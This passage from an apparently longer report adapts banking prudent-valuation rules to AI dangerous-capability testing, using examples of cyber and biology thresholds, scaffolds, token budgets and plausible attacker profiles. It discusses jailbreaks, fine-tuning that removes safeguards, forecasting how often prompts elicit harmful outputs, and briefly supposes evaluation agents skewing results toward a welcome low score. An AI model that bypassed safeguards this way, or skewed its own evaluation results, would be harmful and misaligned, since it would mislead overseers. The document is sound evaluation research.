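OpenAI's cards do much better than this in some respects. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that informed each threshold decision from "additional informational assessments". The GPT-6 Astra card lets a reader work out how much of each High-level biology score depends on refusals. It also gives the scaffold, effort level, number of helper agents and time taken for the browser attack, but not how many attempts failed or what they cost.

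The missing details matter less for the browser attack because it succeeded. A model that has broken into a fully protected browser without help has shown that it can, and a weaker result from another scaffold wouldn't change that. But a model that fails might succeed with a setup that the testers didn't try. Readers therefore need the most detail about elicitation when a developer reports that a model is below a threshold.

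The published record has the least detail on elicitation. For the biology tests at the Critical level, the card gives one or two scores per test, and where there are two, they differ mainly in whether the model had learned to refuse. On the gene-therapy virus test, the model scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The card includes no results for that test from other scaffolds or from a version fine-tuned for the task, so a reader can't tell whether another month of work would have produced 0.53 or 0.65.

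## Which elicitation setups should count as plausible?

A bank that builds a range for the model risk adjustment may include only "alternative appropriate" approaches, and the uncertainty it measures comes from models "used by market participants". An evaluator who wants a comparable range of scores also needs a rule for which elicitation setups to include. Without one, a developer could test three nearly identical setups and report a very narrow range, or a critic could insist on a setup that only a large intelligence service could build. The setups that such a rule allows form the plausible set.

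### What limits the bank's choice

Outside evidence limits which models a bank can choose. Where a bank bases its adjustments on market data, the European Commission tells it to consider exchange prices, trades in the same or a very similar instrument, brokers' quotes, consensus services (which pool valuations from several dealers) and counterparties' collateral valuations. Collateral valuations are useful for contracts that never trade, because the two sides of a derivative each value it regularly to work out how much collateral one must give the other. If the bank values a contract at €10 million and the other side values it at €9 million, the bank learns that someone with money at stake disagrees.

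AI testing has only partial counterparts to this evidence.

| In banking | Nearest counterpart in AI testing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Other dealers' valuations | Scores that outside evaluators get with their own scaffolds | There are few such evaluators, and they have little time |
| Observed trades | Known cases of misuse | Attackers hide what they do |
| Independent price check | A retest by a team that did not build the original setup | The team has no outside price to compare with |
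| Collateral valuations | None | Attackers don't disclose what they can get from a model |

The EU's Code of Practice would supply some of the missing evidence after release. Its monitoring section, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, suggests bug bounties, public leaderboards, and watching software repositories, known malware and online forums. Developers must also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe.

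Even good monitoring of AI use would produce one-sided evidence. A trade can show a bank that its valuation was too high or too low. A known attack shows that an AI model can do at least that much, but a year without known attacks shows very little, because nobody knows who tried or how hard. Evidence from use will therefore mostly raise the top of a range of scores and seldom lower it.

### Who takes the buyer's place?

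Other market participants matter to a bank as possible buyers. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the equivalent is the person who would use the model to do harm, since they would decide how much effort to put into elicitation.

Ordinary users are the easiest group to study. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes them as people who don't modify a model and rely on ready-made software and published jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its refusals. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models. Ordinary users are a sensible reference group for accidents but a poor one for deliberate misuse, because one capable attacker can cause serious harm.

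Their setups also tend to be weak in several ways at once, and the weaknesses compound. *Frontier Lag* illustrates this with nine features of a setup, such as its tools, scaffold and reasoning mode. If each feature delivers 95% of what it could and the losses multiply, the setup delivers 63%. At 90% each, it delivers 39%. The real loss may be smaller, since a strong feature can make up for a weak one, but a range built from ordinary setups would still be too low.

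A capable attacker with a stated budget is a better choice. It is also the closest to existing rules, because the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) ties elicitation to the "misuse actors" in each risk scenario. But developers rarely describe these attackers in enough detail for an elicitation setup to match them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected the descriptions in twelve developers' safety policies. Magic, a small company, was unusually specific and described a talented computer science undergraduate who works for three months and spends $1 million on computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and several described no attacker at all.

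Microsoft's policy is to extrapolate its elicitation resources to those of the attackers it worries about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored a policy with this wording at 75% on this point, but recommended stating what resources the attackers are assumed to have. Without that information, nobody can check whether the developer matched those resources. Zhang, for instance, asks whether five or a hundred attempts at a task would be more realistic given an attacker's time and money.

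The most cautious candidate is the best elicitation that anyone will devise while the model is in use. This matters most for safety, because a model released in January may do its worst damage with a scaffold that someone writes in October. But it can't define the set alone, because evaluators can't run scaffolds that don't exist yet, and reasonable people could disagree about them indefinitely.

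The bank avoids this problem by revaluing every quarter. Its prudent value has to hold only for the day of measurement, and if dealers adopt a better valuation model next year, the bank can include it then. An AI developer can do something similar only if it can still change or withdraw its AI model after a bad result.

The capable attacker is therefore the best replacement for the market participant, provided the definition also states how long the assessment must hold. The range should include elicitation improvements made during that period, even though the evaluator has to estimate some of them.

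### Why public weights change the answer

A developer that keeps a model behind an interface can watch for misuse, block accounts, retest the model and withdraw it. An attacker normally can't alter the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. But Tse and colleagues point out that some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can override its safeguards. These protections also fail if someone steals the weights.

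When the weights are public, the developer loses all these controls. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse such a model into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can fine-tune the whole model, and well-resourced groups comparable to the original developer. One release reaches all four groups, and they can build on each other's work. For example, if a professional team removes the safeguards and publishes its version, an ordinary user can download it.

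An attacker's own skill is therefore a much weaker guide to what that attacker can do with an open model. The evaluator has to consider which setups the most skilled people are likely to share. Some attackers still can't afford the computing power needed to run and fine-tune the largest open models, and the best setups may stay private.

Tse and colleagues want developers to assess the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible. OpenAI did roughly this with its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that even these versions did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold. That comparison helped justify the release, although any weakness in how OpenAI tested o3 also weakens that justification.

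The framework also recommends lower capability thresholds for open models. This makes sense if the developer tests the model as released, since attackers will improve it. If the score already comes from a maliciously fine-tuned version, lowering the threshold for the same reason would count the fine-tuning twice. A somewhat lower threshold could still be right because the developer can't monitor or recall an open model, but the report should give that as a separate reason.

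Public weights also lengthen the period that the assessment must cover. For a hosted model, that period can end at the next full retest. For an open model, it should probably last until a model clearly stronger at the dangerous task is available to download, because attackers would then have little reason to use the old one. A newer model that is better in general might not replace the old one for a would-be bioterrorist if its developer had removed hazardous biology from its training data.

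A developer can gather more evidence before it makes a release it can't reverse. With GLM-5.3, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model, then opened wider access through an interface, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Each stage before publication gives outsiders a chance to find better setups while the developer can still withhold the weights.

### A usable definition

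A setup belongs to the plausible set if a stated attacker could build or obtain it, and would have reason to use it, at some time in the period that the assessment covers. The evaluator has to specify six things:

- **Actor:** who the attackers are, how many there are and what they want
- **Skill:** what they can do with AI models, and what they already know about the field
- **Money:** how much they can spend on the whole operation, including computing
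- **Time:** how long they have to prepare and carry it out
- **Access:** which version of the model they can reach, whether they can change its weights, and what other tools they have
- **Period:** how long the assessment must remain valid

The first five draw on the six attributes in Zhang's taxonomy, which come from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybercrime. Zhang divides money into five levels, from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time into five, from under a day to over six months. The levels are rough. Those for time combine two different phases of an attack, since they draw on how long terrorists spent planning and how long hackers stayed inside a network before discovery. But the levels are still much easier to check than a description such as "well-resourced".

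"Build or obtain" matters because attackers can use other people's scaffolds. "Would have reason to use it" excludes setups much worse than what the attacker could easily manage, just as "appropriate" excludes a pricing model that no dealer would use. Without this condition, a developer could add weak setups to lower a percentile.

### One cyber capability, worked through

One capability to evaluate is breaking into a company's network and completing the attack without human help. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* includes a suitable test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

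Zhang describes one possible attacker, a criminal group of five with an informal leader. The group can write software around a model but can't alter its weights. It knows little about its target, has between $50,000 and $1 million, and wants to finish within a week. Suppose the hosted version of the model is due for its next full assessment in six months.

| Setup | Hosted model | Public weights | Reason |
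|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop, 2.5 million tokens | No | No | The group can easily afford something better |
| Best public scaffold, 50 million tokens, repeated attempts | Yes | Yes | The group can download the scaffold and pay for the computing |
| The same scaffold with standard hacking tools added | Yes | Yes | The group has the skill to connect them |
| Version of the model without refusal training | Yes, as a stand-in | Yes | A jailbreak may have the same effect on a hosted model |
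| Version fine-tuned for hacking | Only if the developer offers fine-tuning | Yes | The group can't alter weights but can download someone else's version |
| Private scaffold that takes specialists two weeks | No | Probably | The group has only a week, but someone may publish a similar scaffold in the longer period |
| Hints from an expert who knows the network | No | No | The capability is to finish without human help |

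Money hardly limits the computing budget, since $50,000 would cover more than 800 attempts even at $60 each, the most that AISI paid for 50 million tokens. A group that only wants money can also move on to another company if a failed attempt alerts the first, so the evaluator should count setups with many attempts as plausible.

The last row shows that the definition of the capability also limits the set. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is much more demanding than this example, but it too covers a model acting "without human intervention", in this case to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. A real criminal might well hire an expert to help the model. Testing the two together would be useful, but it would measure a different capability from the one the threshold describes.

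The six-month period adds setups that are too expensive for the group today. AISI notes that larger token budgets become accessible as prices fall. If the evaluator expects the price per token to halve in six months, the range should include runs with twice the tokens the group can afford now. The evaluator can run that test now at today's price.

Future scaffolds are harder to account for. One option is to run a model from last year with today's best scaffolds and see how much its score has risen since its original assessment. The Code of Practice allows for this kind of evidence, since the Future of Life Institute's copy lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties that a safety margin must reflect. The result would only be a rough guide, because newer models may gain more from later improvements than older ones did.

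### Does the choice of attacker decide the result?

One objection is that whoever chooses the attacker can determine the result. In the invented example from the first section, the threshold was 50, and a model scored 38 in a simple loop and 55 with a scaffold that took two weeks to build. If nobody publishes that scaffold, the criminal group's one-week limit excludes it, and the model may stay below the threshold.

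For protecting weights against theft, the European Commission's Code of Practice describes a stronger attacker, an outside group equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Such a group could easily spend two weeks on a scaffold, so the 55 would count and the same model would cross the threshold.

The objection is correct, but leaving out the attacker doesn't solve the problem. Every test assumes some level of effort, and two developers that appear to measure the same risk may have assumed very different levels. Zhang compares this with ratings of companies' environmental and social records, where six agencies' scores correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71. Differences in what the agencies chose to measure caused 38% of the divergence.

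Zhang would have developers record their assumptions before testing, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. This would stop a developer from picking the attacker after seeing the scores, but not from picking a weak one at the start. A developer shouldn't have full control over the choice of attacker, just as a bank can't declare that it will sell only to generous buyers.

Some thresholds partly answer the question by specifying the kind of person they concern, such as a novice or an expert team. For the rest, a regulator could specify the weakest attacker developers must consider for each type of harm and let them test against stronger ones. The code's description of ten professionals would be a reasonable start for cyberattacks, although the European Commission wrote it for a different purpose. The regulator would need a separate description for biology.

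### Setups that the tester cannot run

The definition may also admit setups that the tester lacks the time or staff to try. For example, matching the work of ten people over three months would take about 30 people in 20 business days, the minimum the European Commission considers appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio had only about 15 business days with OpenAI's November model.

Testers have some advantages that make up for this. The code entitles them to adequate computing budgets and engineering support and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings and to a version that doesn't refuse requests. Most attackers on a hosted model would have no such access and would lose time getting around safeguards that testers can switch off.

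However, computing can cost the tester more than the attacker, because a criminal needs only one successful attack while an evaluator has to estimate a success rate. At AISI's average of about $10 per attempt, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000 for one setup and $200,000 for 20. AISI and Irregular suggest tracking the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This normally falls as the token budget grows, then rises once extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that are unlikely to succeed. A tester could avoid wasting money by using the budget with the lowest cost per success, but should still run some attempts with larger budgets, because an attacker with one valuable target may not care about efficiency.

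If the tester leaves out the setups it can't run, the range becomes narrower only because the tester lacks resources. A bank that can't run alternative models still has to estimate the adjustment by judgement. An evaluator should likewise keep the untested setups in the plausible set, name them in the report and estimate what they might add. A large developer should be able to afford many of them. Zhang puts the cost of training a frontier model above $10 million, so a developer that trains one should be able to match an attacker with €1 million. An outside evaluator may have neither the money nor the access, and can only report which setups it couldn't try.

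## Can "90% confident" be given a meaning across elicitation setups?

After running as many plausible setups as it can, an evaluator has a list of scores and needs one cautious number. Copying the bank's method would mean taking the 90th percentile of the list. That number is too low, and running more setups can lower it further.

### Why a direct copy fails

Suppose an evaluator runs twelve setups on the same model, and they solve the following percentages of the tasks:

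22, 25, 28, 30, 31, 33, 35, 38, 41, 44, 47, 58

A cautious score for a dangerous capability is a high one, so the evaluator looks for the lowest score that at least 90% of the setups don't exceed. Nine-tenths of twelve setups is 10.8, which rounds up to 11, and the eleventh-lowest score is 47%. But the model has already scored 58% in one setup, which is 11 percentage points above the supposedly cautious figure.

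Adding weak setups makes this worse. If the developer adds twelve setups that all score under 22%, the 90% point becomes the 22nd of 24 scores, which is 44%, even though the model hasn't changed and nobody has learned anything new about its best performance. Adding two more versions of the best setup to the original set would instead raise the 90% point from 47% to 58%. A rule about which setups are plausible would exclude the weakest ones, but it wouldn't settle whether two similar scaffolds count as one setup or two.

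The percentile works better for a bank because the buyer, not the bank, chooses the model that sets the exit price, and the bank may meet a generous buyer or a stingy one. If it has only a one-in-ten chance of meeting a buyer with a very low valuation, it can reasonably ignore that valuation. In the ten-model example, the prudent value was 93 even though one model gave 90.

An attacker does choose the setup. Someone who can get 58% has no reason to settle for 47%, so the evaluator wants to know:

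C = the highest p(s) among all setups s in the plausible set

Here p(s) is the share of tasks that setup s would solve in the long run. The best setup tested so far gives a floor for C, and the scores in the 20s and 30s hardly matter. The list of scores stops at that setup, although the plausible set probably contains stronger ones that nobody has run.

Many attackers may never find the best setup, and a percentile would be right for a single attacker who picked a setup at random. But if k attackers each pick one independently, the chance that none of them exceeds a score y is F(y)^k, where F(y) is the share of setups that score y or less. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) uses the same formula to work out how good the best of k randomly chosen training settings will be. For 90% confidence that no attacker exceeds y, y must be the 90th percentile with one attacker,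 about the 99th with ten and about the 99.9th with a hundred. An evaluator would have to draw 230 setups at random to have a 90% chance of including at least one above the 99th percentile. Attackers also copy each other, so the best setup can spread after only one finds it.

### Noise within each score

Article 11 keeps uncertainty about market inputs out of the model risk adjustment and leaves it to Article 9. An evaluator needs a similar separation, because a score of 58% on 100 tasks is only an estimate of that setup's long-run success rate. With one attempt per task, its standard error is roughly:

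√(0.58 × 0.42 / 100) = 4.9 percentage points

The evaluator can therefore be about 90% confident that the setup's long-run rate is below 58 + 1.28 × 4.9, or 64%. This is a valid use of "90% confident", but it accounts only for chance variation in the tasks and runs, not for the choice of setup.

Starace separated the two kinds of uncertainty in the scaffold experiment by resampling the questions 5,000 times, using the same resampled questions for all three scaffolds each time. This gives a confidence interval for the gap between the best and worst scaffold, with the scaffolds held fixed. Starace calls GPT-5.5's six-point gap on Level 2 borderline because its interval narrowly excludes zero. Even "borderline" overstates the evidence, because the highest score minus the lowest can't be negative. Noise alone produces a positive gap, so the interval would usually exclude zero even if all three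 scaffolds were equally good.

A range of scores is hard to interpret when it mixes the effects of questions and prompting. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models protect personal information, gives each model's lowest and highest accuracy across many variants, such as 65% and 98% for Llama-3.1-70B. But each variant combines a question with a way of phrasing it, and some questions were easy or hard for the models regardless of phrasing. Much of the 33-point range therefore probably comes from the questions, and an evaluator who attributed all of it to prompting would overstate the effect of prompting.

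Noise also biases the result upward when the evaluator picks the best of many scores, because the highest score is likely to be partly luck. If all twelve setups had a true success rate of 40% and their errors were independent, the best score would average about 48%. The bias is smaller when every setup is tested on the same tasks, since an easy selection of tasks raises all the scores together.

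The cleanest remedy is to run the winning setup again on fresh tasks and report the second result. If a rerun isn't possible, the evaluator can pull the best score towards the average:

corrected score = M + (V − E) / V × (B − M)

M is the average score, B the best score, V the variance of the scores and E the part of that variance due to sampling error. The twelve scores average 36% and have a variance of about 105, of which about 23 would be sampling error with 100 tasks. This gives a corrected score of about 53%. The formula assumes that the setups' true success rates roughly follow a bell curve, so it may understate the success rate of a setup that won because its designer had a much better idea. To keep the arithmetic simple, the rest of this section treats 58% as accurate.

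### Four possible repairs

If a percentile of the tested scores is the wrong number, the evaluator has at least four alternatives.

| Repair | Formula | What the evaluator must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Best tested score | B | Nothing beyond the tests |
| Best score plus a margin | B + m | How large m should be |
| Limit on the unseen maximum | The lowest U for which the chance that C ≤ U is at least 90% | How untested setups relate to tested ones |
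| Forecast of further gains | B + g × log₂(E_A / E_T) | How scores rise with effort |

In the last formula, E_T is the tester's effort, E_A is the attacker's effort and g is the number of points gained each time effort doubles.

### The best tested score

Reporting 58% is the simplest repair, and weak setups can't lower it. It also has a respectable precedent in finance. Cont (2006), in *Model Uncertainty and Its Impact on the Pricing of Derivative Instruments*, proposed a measure that takes every model in a chosen class that reproduces the market prices of traded options, prices the contract with each of them, and subtracts the lowest price from the highest:

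μ = highest price − lowest price

In one example, two models agree on the price of ordinary call options. But for a barrier option, the one with sudden jumps in the share price gives 1.63, while the one without jumps gives 2.73. The difference of 1.10 is 40% of the higher price.

Cont considered weighting the models by probability but decided against it, because nobody has much experience judging how likely one type of pricing model is compared with another, and risk managers already tend to approach model risk by looking at the worst case. The highest and lowest prices depend only on which models are in the set. A 90% point also depends on how the models are weighted, and even counting each model once weights them equally.

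Cont also suggests a margin for a bank that has used one of the models to book a contract. The margin is the difference between the booked value and the unfavourable end of the range. If a developer's headline score is 38% and its best setup solved 58%, the same calculation gives a margin of 20 points and an adjusted score of 58%. The best tested score is therefore Cont's worst case across the setups that someone has run.

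Cont's models must match market prices, and without that requirement the measure could come out anywhere between zero and infinity. Elicitation setups have no equivalent requirement, so the comparison fails here. An evaluator can exclude some falsely high scores, for example by running a scaffold without a language model to check that the scaffold isn't solving the tasks itself, but this doesn't show how high a valid score could go.

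Cont's range narrows as more options trade, because each new price rules out some models, whereas the best tested score can only rise or stay the same as the evaluator tries more setups. A developer that stopped before the twelfth setup would report 47% instead of 58%, so this repair rewards developers for stopping early, much as the bank formula penalises careful accounting.

The best tested score would be cautious enough if testers worked harder on elicitation than any attacker would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers this option because testers can always find some way to improve a score, so elicitation has no natural stopping point. It concludes that working harder than the attacker would probably be too conservative and a poor use of effort, and leaves open how much elicitation is appropriate. That seems right for attackers with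 large budgets, but a large developer could probably do more elicitation than a small criminal group could in a week.

### Adding a margin

A developer that can't match the attacker's effort could add a fixed margin. AISI gained nearly 10 points from two weeks of work on a scaffold, so a margin of 10 would raise the score in the example to 68%. But in the study by McFadyen and colleagues, larger token budgets added between 0.3 and 11.9 points depending on the test, so a margin of 10 would be much too large for some tests and too small for others.

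Adding points also works badly near the ends of the scale, since a model that scores 95% can't gain 10 points. The evaluator could instead multiply the odds of success, which are the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks. A score of 58% has odds of 1.38, and multiplying those odds by 1.5 raises the score to 67%. The same multiplier raises 5% only to 7% and 90% only to 93%.

A margin based on the spread of the tested scores is meant to grow with uncertainty, but adding poor setups would widen the spread and raise the adjusted score, which is the problem of weak setups in reverse. A developer that ran three nearly identical setups would get almost no margin. A fixed margin avoids both problems but treats careful and careless testing alike. Neither kind of margin justifies the "90%" label until someone compares it with what later elicitation achieved.

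### Estimating the best untested setup

Statisticians have methods for estimating a maximum that they haven't observed. The simplest needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If an evaluator draws n setups at random from a large pool and an attacker then draws m more, the chance that the attacker's best beats the evaluator's best is:

m / (n + m)

This follows from symmetry, because each of the n + m setups is equally likely to have the highest score. With twelve tested setups, one more has an 8% chance of beating the best, two more have a 14% chance, and another twelve have a 50% chance. So the evaluator can be 90% confident that 58% won't be beaten only if there is a single new setup. To be as confident with ten new setups, it would need to have tested 90.

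This is the most literal meaning "90% confident" can have here, and it is very weak. Lourie, Cho and He also derived confidence bands for the best of k tries that don't depend on the shape of the distribution. These bands have the same problem, since at some point the data can't supply an upper limit. In a later paper, *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) found that bands of this kind built from 48 tries became useless beyond the best of 8.

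The later paper gets further by assuming a shape. It deals with training settings such as the learning rate, and the idea is that performance near the best settings looks like the top of a smooth hill. If a researcher picks settings at random, the chance of a score above y near the top is then:

((β − y) / (β − α))^(γ/2)

β is the best possible average score, γ is the effective number of settings that matter, and α sets the scale. The full version adds normally distributed noise, which separates a lucky run from a better setting. Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 versions of a model in each of three cases, and the formula closely fitted the best 34–57% of the scores. From only 48 tries, it gave usable confidence bands for searches longer than 48.

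These are impressive results, but the formula is much less useful for twelve elicitation setups. One can make a rough fit by matching it to the two highest scores, 58% and 47%, and ignoring noise. The estimate of the best possible score is then:

β = 58 + 11 / (2^(2/γ) − 1)

β is 69% if two choices matter, 85% if four do, and 100% if six do. We can't reliably tell from twelve scores how many choices matter, so the answer depends largely on the number we assume.

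The theory may not apply to scaffolds. They can differ in discrete ways, such as whether they have a stage for reviewing their own progress, whereas a learning rate can vary smoothly. Engineers also learn from each failure rather than picking designs at random, so their later attempts should be better than their earlier ones. Finally, sampling from today's designs won't produce techniques that haven't been invented yet.

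Extreme-value methods are better suited to prompts, because a tester can generate thousands of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely individual prompts were to get dangerous information out of a model, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. They converted each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

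log(1/n) = aψ + b

The line predicts how often the best prompt in n will succeed. If the best prompt in 100 succeeds 0.01% of the time and the best in 1,000 succeeds 0.1% of the time, the line predicts about 0.6% for the best in 10,000 and about 2% for the best in 100,000. A developer could then see the danger before anyone found those prompts.

Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-case probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, which is clearly better than the 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve for all the scores. But a 90% limit should be too low at most 10% of the time, so the forecast would need an added margin to serve as one. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the attackers'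 prompts and that attackers don't adapt when an attempt fails.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the individual probabilities with fewer samples. They sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrected for the difference, which let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They then used extreme-value theory to predict the worst case among prompts they hadn't tried. Both papers mainly concern whether some prompt will get a model to do something harmful that it can already do. They could help an evaluator estimate how easily attackers can get around refusals, but they are weaker evidence about how much a better scaffold would raise a score on long hacking tasks.

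### Scores across many prompts

Running every setup on every task is expensive, and researchers have found ways to avoid it for prompts. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which estimates the whole distribution of a model's scores over a pool of prompts from a small sample of the possible combinations. It borrows a model from educational testing:

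chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the quality of the prompt and β is the difficulty of the question. PromptEval estimates both from the answers it has, then uses them to predict the results for combinations that nobody ran. On a general knowledge test, it accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 prompts using only as many evaluations as it takes to run two prompts in full, which is 2% of the complete grid.

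Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the points of this distribution as the scores different users would get. The median is typical performance, the 5% point is what someone unfamiliar with prompting might get, and the 95% point is what an expert prompt engineer could achieve. This is the strongest argument for using a percentile, because each number then describes a kind of user. But the 95% point still depends on which prompts are in the pool, and an expert who had tried all of them would use the best one.

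The basic version of PromptEval also assumes that a better prompt helps in the same way on every question. That may be reasonable for differences in wording, but probably not for scaffolds and token budgets. A better scaffold may do nothing on short tasks but allow a model to succeed on long ones it would otherwise fail. An evaluator who relied on this assumption to fill in missing results could badly underestimate how well the best setup performs on the hardest tasks, where the danger probably lies.

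More recent work suggests that prompt wording matters less than the choice of model. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tried 58 prompts on six models that were grading texts for qualities such as rigour and originality, and found that the model usually mattered more. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, put the effect of the prompt at about 14% of the difference between the best and worst of 15 models, but individual models still moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking when the prompt changed. Evaluators can now measure the spread in scores across prompts fairly easily, but it is probably a small part of the spread across complete setups.

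### Forecasting what more effort would add

The best tested score is too low because an attacker may put in more effort than the tester did. The fourth repair allows for this difference, so the evaluator needs to know how the score rises with effort.

In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. Suppose the tester's best setup solved 58% with 10 million tokens per attempt, each doubling had been adding 3 points, and the attacker could afford 80 million. That is three more doublings, so the forecast is:

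58 + 3 × log₂(80 / 10) = 67%

The 67% figure is a central forecast, so to set a 90% limit the evaluator has to allow for forecast error. If the errors in earlier forecasts of this kind had averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the limit would be 67 + 1.28 × 5, or about 73%.

Unlike the other repairs, this one gives developers a reason to test more thoroughly. A developer that tests with 80 million tokens measures performance at that budget instead of forecasting it, so it needs a smaller allowance for error. The addition would also vary by test. On a medical benchmark like HealthBench, where a much larger budget barely changed the results, both g and the addition would be close to zero.

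The forecast is weaker for engineering work. AISI's two weeks on a scaffold give one point on the curve of score against engineering time, and nobody seems to have measured the whole curve. A developer could start by recording its best score after each day of elicitation, but scores would probably jump with each useful idea and stay flat for long stretches in between. A team that stopped during a flat stretch would forecast no further gain. Scores also can't keep rising in a straight line as they approach 100%, so the evaluator should fit the line to the odds of success or use harder tasks.

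### Checking the 90%

Another advantage of a forecast is that later results can prove it wrong. Suppose an evaluator publishes 90% limits for 20 models, each valid for six months. If the limits are accurate, later elicitation should exceed about two of them. Exceeding five or more would be good evidence that the limits are too low, because with accurate and independent limits that would happen only about 4% of the time.

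This would give "90% confident" a clear meaning as a record of past performance. The evaluator would state a limit in advance and count how often it held, without having to pretend that its setups were a random sample of all possible setups. AI evaluators are better placed than banks to do this, because they can measure a model's score again at any time, while a bank may never sell the contract it valued.

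The check has some serious weaknesses:

- Twenty cases are not many. If the limits really held only 70% of the time, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of seeing four failures or fewer.
- Somebody has to keep improving the elicitation of older models, or the limits will seem to hold only because nobody has tried to beat them.
- The failures may come together. A new scaffold that helps every model could break most of the 20 limits in the same month, so they would contain much less evidence than 20 independent cases.

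An evaluator with no track record can test its forecasting method on older models. It would forecast using only the results available when each model was released, then compare the forecast with the best score anyone got in the following six months. This should at least expose a wildly overconfident method.

### Publishing the whole range

Some researchers would object to picking any single point. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) addresses a similar problem in social science, where results often depend on defensible but arbitrary choices of analysis. Its method lists the reasonable ways to analyse the data and displays the results of all of them. *IPMAN* (2026) groups this with related methods under the name "multiverse analysis". One of them, which the economist Edward Leamer proposed in 1983, looks for the smallest and largest estimates, so it is closely related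 to Cont's measure.

Gringras applied specification curves to safety tests. One scaffold lowered measured safety, and this result was statistically significant in all 18 versions of the main analysis. The effect of a scaffold that adds a critic was much less stable. The main analysis showed a fall of 0.8 points, but 74.2% of the 384 versions in a broader, exploratory analysis showed a significant improvement. A reader who saw only one version would not have known that the sign of the effect could change.

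The case for doing this with capability scores is strong. If a developer published all twelve scores, with the setup and cost of each, readers could see which changes raised the score and apply their own assumptions about a plausible attacker. The developer would also find it harder to obscure the 58% by reporting an average.

Specification curves assume that the options being compared are equally justified, which isn't true of elicitation setups. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask when the options in such an analysis are arbitrary and when one is better justified than the others. A researcher choosing between two equally sound ways of handling missing data has no reason to prefer the one with the larger effect. But if a model scores 58% with one valid scaffold and 22% with another, the first scaffold is better at elicitation. The share of scaffolds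 that produce scores below a threshold therefore means very little, even though it makes sense to ask what share of reasonable analyses support a finding.

The curve also ends at the best setup that someone thought of. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) similarly criticizes curves that researchers build by hand for reflecting one analyst's idea of the options. Its AI agents generated 4,392 analyses of a single question about immigration and welfare. Agents could probably also build and test many elicitation setups, which would make it much easier to reach the 90 or 230 in the calculations above. But the agents in that experiment had different personas, explored different parts of the range and then selected results that suited their persona. A developer's agents might do the same if their instructions suggested that a low score would be welcome.

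An evaluator can publish the range and still choose a point. For a dangerous capability, the highest of the twelve scores, 58%, is the most important result. On a chart, most of the scores would lie between 28% and 47%, and a reader could easily dismiss 58% as an outlier, as would be sensible in many fields. The evaluator should therefore mark 58% as the floor and show its forecast limit, 73% in the example, above it.

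## What would the rest of the banking rule become in an AI evaluation report?

A floor and a forecast limit can replace the bank's range of valuations and its 90% point. The rest of the banking rule determines what counts towards the gap, what a bank does when it can't measure the gap, who approves the figure and what the figure costs the bank. Most of these parts suit AI testing with some changes, but the main exception is the aggregation factor, which halves the gap.

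In the twelve-setup example, the best setup solved 58% of the tasks. Suppose the capability threshold is 60% and this time the tester matched the attacker's computing budget, so the main remaining doubt is how much scaffolds will improve in the next six months. A testing institute has retested 19 older models with later scaffolds, and the second-largest gain was 5 points. If the new model resembles the old ones, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, so its chance of gaining more than 5 points is 2 in 20, or 10%. A margin of 5 points therefore gives a 90% limit, and the adjusted score is 63%.

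### Adjustments that only raise the score

A bank's additional valuation adjustments (AVAs) can never be negative. Likewise, an adjusted score should never be lower than the best score from a valid setup. If an outside evaluator got 65% the week after the developer forecast a limit of 63%, the adjusted score would have to be at least 65%.

Developers sometimes have good reason to lower a score, for example because the answers were in the training data or the scaffold did the work instead of the model. Lowering the score then corrects a known error, like a bank adding a missing dividend to its model, so it should happen before the adjustment. But a developer might look for errors only in its high scores. Errors can also make a score too low, as with the software defect that spoiled some of Starace's runs, so the developer should check all twelve setups equally and publish the figures before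 and after any correction.

### Credit for elicitation already done

Under Article 8, a bank deducts only what its accounts have not already allowed for. The equivalent for a test score is:

adjustment = max{0, L − H}

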